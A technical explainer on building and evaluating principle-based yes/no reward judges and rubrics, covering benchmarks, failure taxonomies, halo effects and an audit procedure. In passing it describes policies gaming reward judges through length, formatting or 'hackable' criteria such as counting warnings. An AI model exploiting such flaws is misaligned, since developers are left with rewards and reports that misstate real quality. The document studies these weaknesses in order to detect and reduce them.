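For example, suppose the list contains only accuracy and clarity, and a patient cares only about whether the response states the daily maximum. Suppose also that half the responses in every combination of accurate or inaccurate and clear or unclear state it. The best prediction from the list is then 0.5 for every response. The mean squared error is 0.25, which is the variance of a quantity that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

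The theorem is correct, but R is constructed after the list is fixed. The theorem therefore shows only that every list misses some possible notion of quality, which may be one that nobody cares about. Chen and colleagues go further and write that the probability of a fixed rubric staying aligned with true quality approaches zero as tasks become more diverse. The proof doesn't support this, since it doesn't involve any probability distribution over notions of quality.

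The theorem also covers only weighted sums. Suppose responses meet each of two checks half the time, independently, and the good responses are those that meet exactly one. No weighted sum of the checks can predict quality here, but the rule "exactly one yes" predicts it perfectly.

Gupta and colleagues use the theorem to argue for writing new criteria for every prompt, but the same proof applies to those criteria. If a model always writes the same list for the same prompt, the verdict on the first criterion in the list is a fixed function of the prompt and the response, and so is the verdict on each later criterion. As long as the lists have a maximum length, there are finitely many such functions, so some R is at right angles to all of them.

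The evidence for prompt-specific criteria therefore has to come from experiments, and the results in *CARMO* are mixed. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, another benchmark of response pairs, such criteria raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80.4% to 82.4% compared with a standard judging prompt, but lowered GPT-4's from 79.9% to 78.0%. Gupta and colleagues say the theorem offers insight into how fixed criteria can fail, but does not refute the performance of fixed criteria in real settings. The theorem does give developers a reason to look again for missing criteria whenever the prompts change.

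### Whether the list predicts quality

Researchers usually test whether a list of principles predicts people's preferences by scoring pairs of responses with it and counting how often the preferred response gets the higher score. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses this test on nine sets of response pairs and gives half credit for ties. Ties are common with yes/no checks because, for example, five equally weighted checks allow only six scores.

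The treatment of ties can change what an accuracy figure means. In its test on RubricBench, *Rubricon* counts only comparisons in which the two scores differ by more than 0.10, which leaves between 46% and 62% of the 3,441 comparisons, depending on the method. The resulting accuracy covers only the pairs that a list of principles separates clearly, but a policy in training receives a reward for every response, including those with close scores.

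Rubrics can also be tested against measures other than human preferences. Chen and colleagues describe a study, cited as Chen et al. (2026a), that compared the dimensions of a rubric with conversion rates, meaning the share of customers who took a desired step, such as a purchase. Some dimensions correlated strongly with conversion and others hardly at all. Consistency tests would not have revealed this, because judges can agree perfectly on a useless dimension.

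Useless dimensions also weaken the useful ones when developers average them. Suppose that one of k checks has a correlation of r with the outcome, and that the other checks are unrelated to the outcome and to each other. If all of them vary equally, then:

correlation of the average with the outcome = r / √k

If a check had a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, an average that included it would have a correlation of only 0.3 with four checks and 0.2 with nine. This is a good argument against adding principles just to be thorough. Conversion is a risky target because a sales message can convert customers by misleading them. The outcome in a prediction test must be one that the developers would be happy for the policy to pursue.

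*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies rubric failures into eight types, which can help diagnose a list that predicts poorly. The types are based on three experts' annotations of 85 rubrics from five sources. The examples in the table are invented for the paracetamol prompt, and the percentages are the shares of human-written and model-written rubrics with each failure.

| Failure | What is wrong | Example | Human | Model |
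|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | a value word with no objective anchor | "is suitably cautious" | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | several requirements in one item | "states the dose, the interval and the maximum" | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded | a factual check without the fact needed to apply it | "gives the right maximum" | 42% | 47% |
| Misaligned or rigid | the wrong goal, or needless strictness | "names a brand" | 63% | 20% |
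| Missing criteria | no item for an expected requirement | nothing about the maximum | 47% | 37% |
| Redundant | two items for the same requirement | "is concise" and "avoids padding" | 26% | 23% |
| Low signal | good and bad responses score about the same | "mentions paracetamol" | 21% | 40% |
| Hackable | a top score is easy without a better response | "contains five warnings" | 0% | 13% |

In this small sample, models tended to write vague criteria and people overly strict ones. Many of the principles Wang and colleagues extracted, such as "clarity", would probably count as subjective, because a single word can't contain an anchor.

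On two of the model-written sources, a judge was more likely to disagree with people when using rubrics with more of these failures, but the correlation was weak (0.162). The number of failures accounts for less than 3% of the variation in disagreement. *RIFT* is more useful for deciding how to repair a rubric than for deciding whether it works.

Dixit and Hosseini tested whether one of the failures, bundling several requirements into one item, affects scores. Suppose a criterion worth three points requires at least one of three warnings, about cold remedies, alcohol or liver disease. A response with one warning gets all three points. If the criterion is split into three worth one point each, the same response gets only one. Splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the affected conversations, while splitting "all of" criteria raised them by 19 points.

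The ranking of the six models compared did not change. That is reassuring for a benchmark but less so for training, where GRPO compares individual responses to the same prompt. Splitting a criterion isn't always an improvement either, because a physician who wrote "at least one of" may have meant that any one item was enough.

When language models diagnose faulty rubrics, the results depend heavily on which model is used. Dixit and Hosseini had five models look for the *RIFT* failures in HealthBench Professional, and the share of rubrics flagged as hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%. Pairs of models agreed poorly on which items failed, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the type of failure. The same models agreed well when they graded responses, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88, so a model that is good at grading may still be poor at finding flaws in the criteria.

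### An audit before training

These results suggest a procedure that a small team could complete before it starts training. The sample sizes and cut-offs below are suggestions, and the team should set its own before seeing any results.

To test faithfulness, the team draws 400 extracted principles at random. At an accuracy of about 89%, this narrows the margin of error from 5.5 points to about 3. Three people who had no part in the extraction label all 400, which would take each of them a little over three hours at the pace of Wang and colleagues' volunteers. They judge separately whether the comment raises the principle and whether the verdict matches the comment. A subject expert then reads the prompt and the response and decides whether the comment was right. If more than about one in ten principles fails, the team should revise the extraction prompt and repeat the test on a new sample.

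To test whether the extracted list is complete, two experts each write their own criteria for 100 prompts without seeing the list or each other's work. The team then counts how many of their criteria the list covers. In data like Wang and colleagues', each example has only one principle, so the comparison should use all the principles attached to similar prompts. The team can also record whether the missing criteria are mostly things to include or things to avoid, since an imbalance can cause problems in training.

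The overlap between the experts gives an estimate of what both of them missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping:

estimated total = (first expert's count × second expert's count) / number in common

Suppose one expert writes 500 criteria, the other writes 450, and 300 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 500 × 450 / 300 = 750. Together the experts found 650 different criteria, so about 100 are probably still missing. The formula assumes that the experts' omissions are independent. But both are likely to remember the daily maximum and forget something obscure, so the true number missing is probably higher.

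The experts should also mark which of the criteria missing from the list are essential, meaning that a response that fails them could do harm. The team should not start training until the list includes all of them. Even if the experts find no essential criterion missing in 100 prompts, the true share of prompts with such a gap could still be as high as about 3%.

To test how well the principles predict human preferences, the team collects 300 new pairs of responses and has people choose the better response in each pair without seeing any criteria. Some pairs should be ordinary, and in others the worse response should be longer or better formatted. The same judge model then scores every pair with no list, with the extracted list and with the experts' list, and a tie counts as half a correct answer. At an accuracy of around 60%, 300 pairs give a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points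 for each condition.

The project should stop if the extracted list does no better than no list. If the experts' list does clearly better, the judge can apply good criteria and the team needs to find better ones. If the experts' list also fails, either the judge can't apply the criteria or the quality of this kind of response can't be broken down into separate checks. In either case, collecting more principles won't help.

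## Building a judge that answers yes or no about a principle

Once a list of principles passes the audit, a judge has to apply it. A training run can require tens of thousands of verdicts, so speed matters as well as accuracy.

### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a general language model with suitable instructions. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework, puts each criterion to the model in a separate call and counts "met" as 1 and "unmet" as 0. A prompted judge needs no training, and developers can replace the model whenever a better one comes out. But how it interprets a term like "clarity" depends on the model, and it often gives no probability with its verdict. The prompted judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for instance, return only a verdict and an explanation. Accuracy also varies widely between models, as OpenAI found with its safety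 propositions.

Wang and colleagues trained two judges on the roughly 33,000 samples left after filtering. One judge, which answers with a single token, started as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general model with 70 billion parameters. Its input is the conversation followed by a question about whether the response satisfies the named principle, ending with "Only answer Yes or No." They trained it for one pass through the samples, increasing the probability it gives to the annotators' verdict on each one.

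The other judge reasons before it answers. Wang and colleagues started with Qwen3-32B and prompted it to think step by step, cite evidence from the conversation and finish with a final judgement. They trained it with GRPO, the same algorithm they later used on the policy. For each sample, the judge writes eight chains of reasoning, and the algorithm reinforces those that lead towards the annotators' verdict.

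| | One-token judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters |
| Time per task | under 0.1 seconds | over 10 seconds |
| Training | 24 node-hours | 512 node-hours |
| Explanation | none | written reasoning |

Each node is a machine with eight H100 GPUs, so training took about 4,100 GPU-hours for the reasoning judge and about 190 for the one-token judge.

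The difference in speed adds up when the judge supplies rewards. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the policy writes four responses to each of 128 prompts per step, and the version they kept came from step 170, so training it took about 87,000 verdicts. One after another, these would take less than two and a half hours at 0.1 seconds each, but ten days at 10 seconds each. Real systems grade many responses at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing. Five checks per response, as in the paracetamol example, would multiply both times by five.

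### From a verdict to a score

Neither trained judge simply returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and Wang and colleagues compute the reward from two of these probabilities:

score = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

The logarithms are natural. If the judge gives yes a probability of 0.9 and no 0.1, the score is −0.1 − (−2.3) = 2.2. The two probabilities normally add to almost exactly 1 because the judge has learned to answer only yes or no.

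| P(Yes) | P(No) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −4.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.6 |

The model card for the one-token judge, NVIDIA's *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Principle* (2025), includes an example with the prompt "What is 1+1?" and the principle "correctness". The response "1+1=2" scores 4.875, which corresponds to a probability of yes of about 99.2%, and "1+1=3" scores −4.875, which corresponds to about 0.8%.

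The labels are binary, but the reward is a continuous measure of the judge's learned confidence. Chen and colleagues describe yes/no criteria as a matter of "whether" rather than "how much", but the continuous score reintroduces "how much". Suppose two responses to the paracetamol prompt both pass on accuracy, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.99. An exact-match reward would treat them as equal, whereas here they score 2.2 and 4.6, so the policy learns to write more like the second. This difference is useful because GRPO provides no training signal when all the responses in a group have the same reward.

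But nobody labelled the difference between those two responses. The annotators' verdicts were yes or no, and the team had discarded every "partially". NVIDIA describes the score as the extent to which a response fulfils the principle, but the judge was trained to predict whether people would say yes, so a response that fulfils the principle less can score higher. A response that repeats one sentence word for word obviously fails "avoidance of repetition", so a good judge would give a yes very low probability. Another response might make the same point in six differently worded paragraphs. That is worse to read, but the failure is less obvious, so the judge may give it a higher score.

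The score's zero point isn't entirely neutral either. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues balanced the yes and no labels within each principle by discarding the surplus, which left slightly under half of the samples. Roughly three-quarters of the original labels therefore matched the more common answer for their principle, although principles that appear only once or twice inflate this figure. A judge could get most of its training labels right by reading the principle and ignoring the response. If annotators say yes to clarity 76% of the time, a judge that relied only on this rate would score every response at about +1.2 for clarity.

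*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates a similar weakness in written rubrics, whose text may give away the likely verdict without the response. This doesn't affect the ranking of two responses judged on the same principle, because both get the same bonus. It matters when someone reads a single score on its own, which is the use Wang and colleagues have in mind when they call yes/no rewards more interpretable than Bradley-Terry scores. Training on the balanced data, which was half as large, did not improve the rankings. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.5% on one of their two main benchmarks and stayed at 76.3% on the other.

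The software that runs the reasoning judge reports only the 20 most probable tokens. If either "Yes" or "No" is missing from them, Wang and colleagues set the reward to −50, which they say discourages extreme confidence. Taken literally, this rule also gives −50 to a response so good that "No" drops off the list.

### The one-token judge against a Bradley-Terry model

The paper's closest comparison is between the one-token judge and a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences for the same prompts and responses. Training them took similar amounts of compute (24 and 30 node-hours). The paper then tested whether each model scored the better response higher in pairs from RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

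*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) collected 350 pairs of responses in which one is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle mistake. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, so they are similar in style. The questions cover knowledge (154 pairs), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42).

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) deliberately varies the style of the responses it compares. Its chat section uses a correct response and a version with a factual error, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the incorrect response has the more elaborate style in the three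 hard ones.

In one of their examples, a reward model gives a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. It gives 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raises its score to 4.66, so the extra words affect the score far more than the error does. Some of the hard comparisons involve much larger differences in length. In the chat section, the concise correct responses average 40 tokens and the incorrect ones with Markdown average 489.

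| Accuracy | One-token judge | Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 85.5% | 89.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 84.9% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 80.5% | 64.2% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 83.6% | 78.5% |
| JudgeBench | 76.3% | 68.9% |

The whole gain on RM-Bench comes from the hard comparisons, which add 5.4 points to the overall average, while the easy and normal ones together subtract 0.3. The judge probably does better on hard comparisons and worse on easy ones because it relies less on length and formatting. A model that favours long, well-formatted text gets many easy pairs right without finding the error, because the correct response is longer, but this bias leads it to the wrong response on hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of how to remove such biases from reward models, gives the same interpretation. The Bradley-Terry model's accuracy drops by 25 points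 between easy and hard pairs, and the one-token judge's by only 5. For training, the gain on hard pairs matters more than the small loss on easy ones, since a policy can make its responses longer much more easily than it can make them right.

The improvement also depends on the subject. In RM-Bench's chat section, the one-token judge leads by 11.7 points, but in mathematics it is 0.8 points behind. On JudgeBench, it gets 26 more pairs right than the Bradley-Terry model, 17 of them on knowledge questions, but both get 46 of the 56 mathematics pairs right. Naming a principle may keep style from influencing the judge's verdict, but it doesn't help the judge work through the mathematics.

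Most of the advantage disappears with an 8-billion-parameter base model. The one-token judge scores 72.5% on RM-Bench and 64.0% on JudgeBench, against 71.4% and 62.9% for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. The pattern across difficulty levels is similar, with 63.7% against 56.6% on hard pairs and 80.2% against 82.9% on easy ones. The small judge therefore also seems less swayed by style, but it isn't good enough at finding errors for this to raise its overall scores much.

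### How much the choice of principle contributes

In these tests, Wang and colleagues gave the one-token judge a different principle for each category of question, such as "correctness of answer" for mathematics and "accuracy of facts" for chat. The Bradley-Terry model did not have this help. Two further experiments make it possible to separate the effects of choosing principles by category from those of training. In one, they trained a yes/no judge on a single principle, helpfulness. In the other, they tested the judge that had been trained on many principles, using "accuracy of information" as the principle for every question.

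| Judge | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 64.2% | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes/no, trained only on helpfulness | 72.2% | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Trained on many principles, tested with one | 79.6% | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Trained on many principles, tested with one chosen per category | 80.5% | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The judge's resistance to style comes almost entirely from training. Training on yes/no labels for helpfulness raises accuracy on hard pairs by 8 points, and training on many principles adds another 7.4. Choosing a principle per category adds less than a point. On JudgeBench, by contrast, choosing the principle per category accounts for 5.4 of the 7.4 points by which the judge beats the Bradley-Terry model.

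Within RM-Bench, choosing the principle helped most on the safety questions. Some of these prompts are harmful, and a good response refuses them. Others only sound alarming, like a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and a good response answers them. The judge's principle was "safety compliance" for the harmful prompts and "compliance with prompt instructions" for the others. Choosing between the two requires already knowing which prompts to refuse, which is part of what the judge is supposed to work out. With these principles the judge was correct 96.9% of the time, compared with 92.2% when it used "accuracy of information" for every prompt, which was close to the Bradley-Terry model's 91.4%.

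This result shows that the principle has some effect on the judge's decisions, since the judge's accuracy changed when the principle did. The results on JudgeBench's knowledge questions are less reassuring. Changing their chosen principle from "accuracy" to "accuracy of information" lowered the score from 74.0% to 70.1%, or by six pairs out of 154. That drop could be chance, but the two phrases mean nearly the same thing, and the team's own similarity filter is meant to treat such phrases as equivalent.

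The exact size of the advantage over Bradley-Terry is also uncertain. The judge scores 76.3% on JudgeBench when principles need a similarity of 0.8 to count as matching, which is the standard threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 gives about 95,000 training samples and a score of 72.3%, while raising it to 0.9 gives 11,000 samples and a score of 73.7%. Every variant that Wang and colleagues trained at this model size beat the Bradley-Terry model's 68.9%, but the standard version tied for the highest score among them, so its 7.4-point lead probably overstates the advantage.

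### PrincipleBench

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test correctness. To test other principles, Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench from annotations that NVIDIA had collected for an earlier dataset but not released. Three annotators had marked responses for faults such as repetition, irrelevant information or the wrong language. The team reworded the faults as seven positive principles and kept a pair of responses only if exactly one fulfilled the principle and all three annotators agreed about both. This left 487 pairs, which include code in 14 programming languages and text in 13 natural languages. Some pairs come from conversations with up to ten earlier turns.

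The one-token judge scores 91.6%, which looks like strong evidence that it follows principles. But the Bradley-Terry model scores 89.5%, and it never sees the principle. The published percentages for each principle correspond to these numbers of correct pairs:

| Principle | Pairs | One-token judge | Bradley-Terry | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of expression | 32 | 29 | 27 | 27 |
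| Accuracy of facts | 94 | 84 | 86 | 79 |
| Alignment with prompt | 59 | 56 | 53 | 47 |
| Avoidance of repetition | 39 | 39 | 35 | 32 |
| Language compliance | 24 | 21 | 20 | 24 |
| Completeness of essential information | 89 | 82 | 79 | 73 |
| Adherence to prompt requirements | 150 | 135 | 136 | 126 |
| Total | 487 | 446 | 436 | 408 |

Giving the judge the principle adds at most ten correct pairs. In ordinary data, a response that fails one principle is usually worse in other ways too. For example, if one explanation of paracetamol repeats itself and the other doesn't, the repetitive one is probably also less careful about the dose. A model can then identify the less repetitive response by picking the better one overall. The one-token judge may be doing this on most of these pairs, and its score would be the same. The best evidence that it isn't comes from the repetition principle, where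 it got all 39 pairs right and the Bradley-Terry model missed four.

The reasoning judge scores 83.8%, lower than every reward model without reasoning in the comparison, although it is the better of the two trained judges on RM-Bench (86.2%) and JudgeBench (81.4%). Wang and colleagues suggest that it gives too much weight to correctness, because developers train reasoning models mainly on mathematics, code and logic. The detailed results only partly fit this explanation. Such a judge should do well on the accuracy pairs, but it got 79 of 94 right, fewer than either of the other two. Its weakest subject was science and mathematics, where it got 34 of 48 pairs right, compared with 43 for the one-token judge.

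The score itself may be part of the problem. Once a judge has written an argument for yes, it is almost certain to answer "Yes". If it passes both responses in a pair, both get very high scores, and tiny differences that have little to do with the principle decide the order. The one-token judge answers without writing an argument first, so its probabilities may retain more information about close cases. This is a guess, but a developer could test it by counting how many of the reasoning judge's errors come from pairs in which both responses received the same verdict.

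Wang and colleagues' two judges differ in base model as well as in reasoning, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse in general. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning on the RewardBench pairs and found that reasoning helped. Wang and colleagues used the reasoning judge to supply the rewards in their main training experiment, despite its weaker record on stated principles, because the popular tests of finished models mostly measure correctness.

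### "Ethical compliance" in logic puzzles

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues list the principle they used for each part of each benchmark. For JudgeBench, they used "accuracy" for knowledge questions, "correctness of answer" for mathematics, "instruction compliance" for coding and "ethical compliance" for reasoning.

The reasoning questions have nothing to do with ethics. According to Tan and colleagues, they come from sources such as Zebra Puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house or owns which pet. Each pair contains one correct response and one incorrect response. Yet when the one-token judge scored the responses for ethical compliance, it ranked the correct one higher in 73 of 98 pairs. When it used "accuracy of information", a much more relevant principle, it ranked the correct one higher in only 68, the same number as the Bradley-Terry model.

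The paper's only stated rule is to use the principle "that best describes the evaluation sub-category", which can't explain this choice. It might be an error in the appendix, or the team may have tried several principles and kept the one with the highest score, though they don't mention doing so. Choosing that way would inflate the result, because the standard error on 98 pairs is about 4.5 points and the best of several equally good principles would score higher by luck alone. The difference of five pairs is also small enough to be chance. The result therefore shows only that an apparently irrelevant principle can work about as well as a relevant one, not that "ethical compliance" is a better principle for logic puzzles.

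That is a problem for the claim of interpretability, which rests on each verdict naming its principle. If the list in the appendix is right, a developer who found a score of +3 for ethical compliance in the training log would reasonably conclude that the response was ethical, when the score actually reflected a correct solution to the puzzle. The score would make sense if the judge reads "compliance" as following the puzzle's instructions, since a correct solution does comply with the clues. Otherwise, the judge may give good responses a higher score on any principle that sounds positive.

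Using "accuracy of information" as the principle for every JudgeBench pair lowered the judge's score from 76.3% to 70.9%, a difference of 19 pairs. This result doesn't clearly support either explanation. The drop shows that the wording of the principle affects the judge's ranking. But one response in every JudgeBench pair is factually or logically wrong, so accuracy should have been a good substitute if the judge applied the meaning of each principle.

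### Halo effects between principles

Researchers who study human raters call a related error the halo effect. A rater forms an overall impression of an essay and lets it influence the separate marks for grammar, argument and structure, so the marks agree with each other more than they should. But people who write clearly often argue well too, so a correlation between marks isn't enough to prove a halo effect.

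Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the halo in 12 language models that graded student essays. The main set consisted of 977 Portuguese essays, each with marks for five competencies. Sunkavalli first fitted a statistical model that predicted every mark from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. The halo is the correlation between what is left over:

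leftover = actual mark − predicted mark

A judge's marks show a halo when the differences between its actual and predicted marks are correlated across criteria. For example, an essay that gets more than the predicted mark for grammar also tends to get more than the predicted mark for argument. The models' marks contained a halo. An initial comparison put it at or above the level of trained human raters, but that comparison used different essays and marking schemes for the models and the people. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same material, no model showed a stronger halo than the more halo-prone of the human raters. It is still an open question whether language models are more prone to the halo than people.

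The halo fell by half when the models marked each competency in a separate call instead of all five at once. The essays had numerical marks rather than yes/no verdicts, but the mechanism should be similar, since a model that has just written "clarity: yes" has that verdict in its context when it judges accuracy. *Autorubric* uses separate calls for this reason, and so does *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* in its main experiments, although it also tests judges that read the whole rubric and return all the verdicts together.

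Wang and colleagues' judges already take one principle per call, so earlier verdicts can't influence them. But half of the halo in Sunkavalli's experiment survived separate calls. The model still reads the whole essay in each call and can form the same overall impression. Each call also adds time, so checking five principles per response would take the one-token judge up to half a second and the reasoning judge at least 50 seconds. A team that has time for only one call per response with a slow judge may have to accept a larger halo.

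### A sharper test of whether the judge follows the principle

The easiest way to improve PrincipleBench would be to add a control that scores all 487 pairs again, each with a principle chosen at random from the other six. A drop in accuracy from 91.6% to near 50% would clearly show that the judge depends on the principle, while a drop to only 88% would mean it mostly grades general quality. The one-token judge takes under 0.1 seconds per response, so it could score every pair on all seven principles in less than 12 minutes.

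A more informative test needs new pairs that differ on one principle only. Someone takes a good response and makes a single change, such as repeating a sentence or replacing a correct figure with a wrong one. The judge then scores both versions on every principle. With repetition added, the score for avoidance of repetition should fall sharply and the score for accuracy should stay the same. The team can summarise the result for each kind of change as:

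selectivity = drop on the changed principle − average drop on the other principles

If repeating a sentence lowers the repetition score by 4 points and the others by 0.5 on average, the selectivity is 3.5. If all the scores drop by 3, the selectivity is zero and the judge has a severe halo effect. People must check the edited versions because some changes affect more than one principle. For example, deleting the daily maximum from the paracetamol response makes it less complete and arguably less accurate.

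Pairs in which each response is better on a different principle are harder still. Suppose response A correctly gives the maximum as eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, but repeats it three times. Response B states the maximum only once, but wrongly gives it as twelve. The table shows invented scores for two judges, one that considers only the principle it is checking and one that is swayed by the quality of the whole response.

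| Principle | Better response | Judge that follows the principle | Judge swayed by overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of facts | A | A: 3.1, B: −3.4 | A: 3.0, B: −3.2 |
| Avoidance of repetition | B | A: −2.8, B: 2.6 | A: 0.9, B: −0.7 |

The judge should get credit only if it ranks the responses correctly on both principles. The two principles favour different responses, so a model that ignores the principle gets one ranking right and the other wrong, and scores zero. This includes any Bradley-Terry model, however good it is at recognising quality. Random guessing would score 25%. With 200 such pairs, a judge that scored 80% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, small enough to distinguish it clearly from both a model that ignores the principle and random guessing.

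The pairs should cover several combinations of principles, and in each combination the response that is better overall should sometimes fail the principle being tested. The test is also worth repeating with near-synonyms. A judge that prefers A for "accuracy" should still prefer it for "accuracy of facts" and "accuracy of information". If it doesn't, the team should choose one wording and use it for both testing and training.

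## Measuring how often the yes/no answers are right

Most tests in the previous section measured whether a judge scores the better of two responses higher. A judge can pass such a test and still get single verdicts wrong. If it gives yes a probability of 0.9 for an accurate response and 0.6 for an inaccurate one, it ranks them correctly but answers yes to both. Many training systems count yes verdicts, so developers also need to know how often a single verdict is right. To find out, they need an independent answer for each check on each response, usually from people.

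### Why plain accuracy misleads

Suppose experts read 100 responses and decide that 90 are factually accurate and 10 are not. One judge answers yes every time. Another answers no for most of the inaccurate responses, but also for some of the accurate ones.

| | Always-yes judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate responses that get a yes | 90 of 90 | 78 of 90 |
| Accurate responses that get a no (false no) | 0 of 90 | 12 of 90 |
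| Inaccurate responses that get a no | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Inaccurate responses that get a yes (false yes) | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 83% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.46 |

The always-yes judge has the higher accuracy, although its verdicts carry no information. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the two groups of responses equal weight:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (false-yes rate + false-no rate) / 2

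The strict judge gives a yes to 20% of failing responses (the false-yes rate) and a no to 13% of passing responses (the false-no rate).

Balanced accuracy also has a direct meaning for training. If a yes earns a reward of 1 and a no earns 0, an accurate response gets an average reward of 0.87 from the strict judge and an inaccurate one gets 0.2. In general:

average reward for passing − average reward for failing = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

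A perfect judge has a gap of 1, the strict judge 0.67 and the always-yes judge 0. The formula describes the average response, so it doesn't account for a policy that learns which failures the judge passes.

Kappa, the measure of agreement from the audit of extracted principles, depends on how common each answer is. If half the responses were inaccurate and the strict judge still made each kind of error at the same rate, its kappa would be 0.67 instead of 0.46. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different shares of yes answers.

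The strict judge is right in 78 of its 80 yes verdicts but only 8 of its 20 no verdicts. Its yes verdicts are therefore more trustworthy, which none of the earlier figures shows.

### RubricEval

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested judges on 3,486 single verdicts. They started with 20,685 criteria that people had written or verified for earlier tests of instruction following, and had nine open models write the responses. They then used language models to produce most of the reference answers:

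1. Four judges (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of DeepSeek V3.2) each graded a response on its whole list of criteria. The team discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The same judges graded each disputed criterion separately and gave reasons. If they now agreed, their shared verdict became the reference answer, and the item went into the easy split (2,034 items).
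3. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons and decided for themselves. If they agreed, the item went into the hard split (1,452 items). If not, the team discarded it.

The table gives balanced accuracy for a selection of judges, along with their part in making the reference answers.

| Judge | Easy | Hard | Part in the reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
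| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 55.7% | one of the four judges |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% | none |
| GPT-4.1 | not reported | 63.1% | one of the four judges |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not reported | 73.6% | final decision on hard items |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not reported | 83.0% | none |
| o3 | not reported | 84.8% | final decision on hard items |

GPT-4o scores 56.0%, which is close to guessing. Its average reward for a response that meets a criterion would be only 0.12 higher than for one that doesn't. But the hard split contains only items on which the four original judges disagreed twice. At least one judge was wrong each time, so their average accuracy on those items couldn't have been above 75%. The low scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are therefore partly due to how the items were selected.

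The bias probably raises o3's score instead, because o3 helped produce the answers it was scored against. DeepSeek-R1 also helped produce them and did much worse, so the advantage may be small. Gemini 3 Pro's 83.0% is more convincing.

Two people also labelled 160 random items from RubricEval, settling their disagreements by discussion. Their answers matched the reference answers 85.0% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. A judge that always agreed with them would therefore score only about 85%. A score near that level could come from a judge that is almost perfect or from one that makes the same mistakes as the models that wrote the reference answers.

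The benchmark excludes about five-sixths of the original criteria, either because the judges agreed on them immediately or because o3 and DeepSeek-R1 couldn't agree on them, so neither split estimates accuracy on an ordinary criterion. In a trial on 506 human-labelled cases, the four judges' unanimous verdicts were right 96.6% of the time.

Accuracy also varies with the kind of criterion, and the pattern differs between judges. GPT-4o was right on 79.0% of criteria about style and tone but only 61.3% of those about the order of items. gpt-oss-120b was most accurate on order (94.7%) and least accurate on staying in an assigned role (81.6%). A developer whose checks mostly concern one kind of requirement could therefore choose the wrong judge by comparing only overall accuracy.

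### Newer judges

In autumn 2026, Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch, who also built *Autorubric*, tested five newer judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Three were inexpensive language models that explain their verdicts. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer, much like Wang and colleagues' one-token judge. All five graded the same 5,003 criterion-response pairs from nine datasets with human labels.

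Two of the datasets consist entirely of yes/no criteria. One has 819 verdicts on students' answers to chemistry exam questions, with grades from teaching assistants. The other has 406 verdicts on HealthBench responses, with labels from physicians.

| Judge | Chemistry, accuracy | HealthBench, accuracy | HealthBench, false-yes rate | HealthBench, false-no rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0% | 77.1% | 31.4% | 15.6% |
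| Decider | 80.3% | 75.4% | 38.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 70.4% | 17.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 79.6% | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 76.4% | 23.9% | 23.4% |

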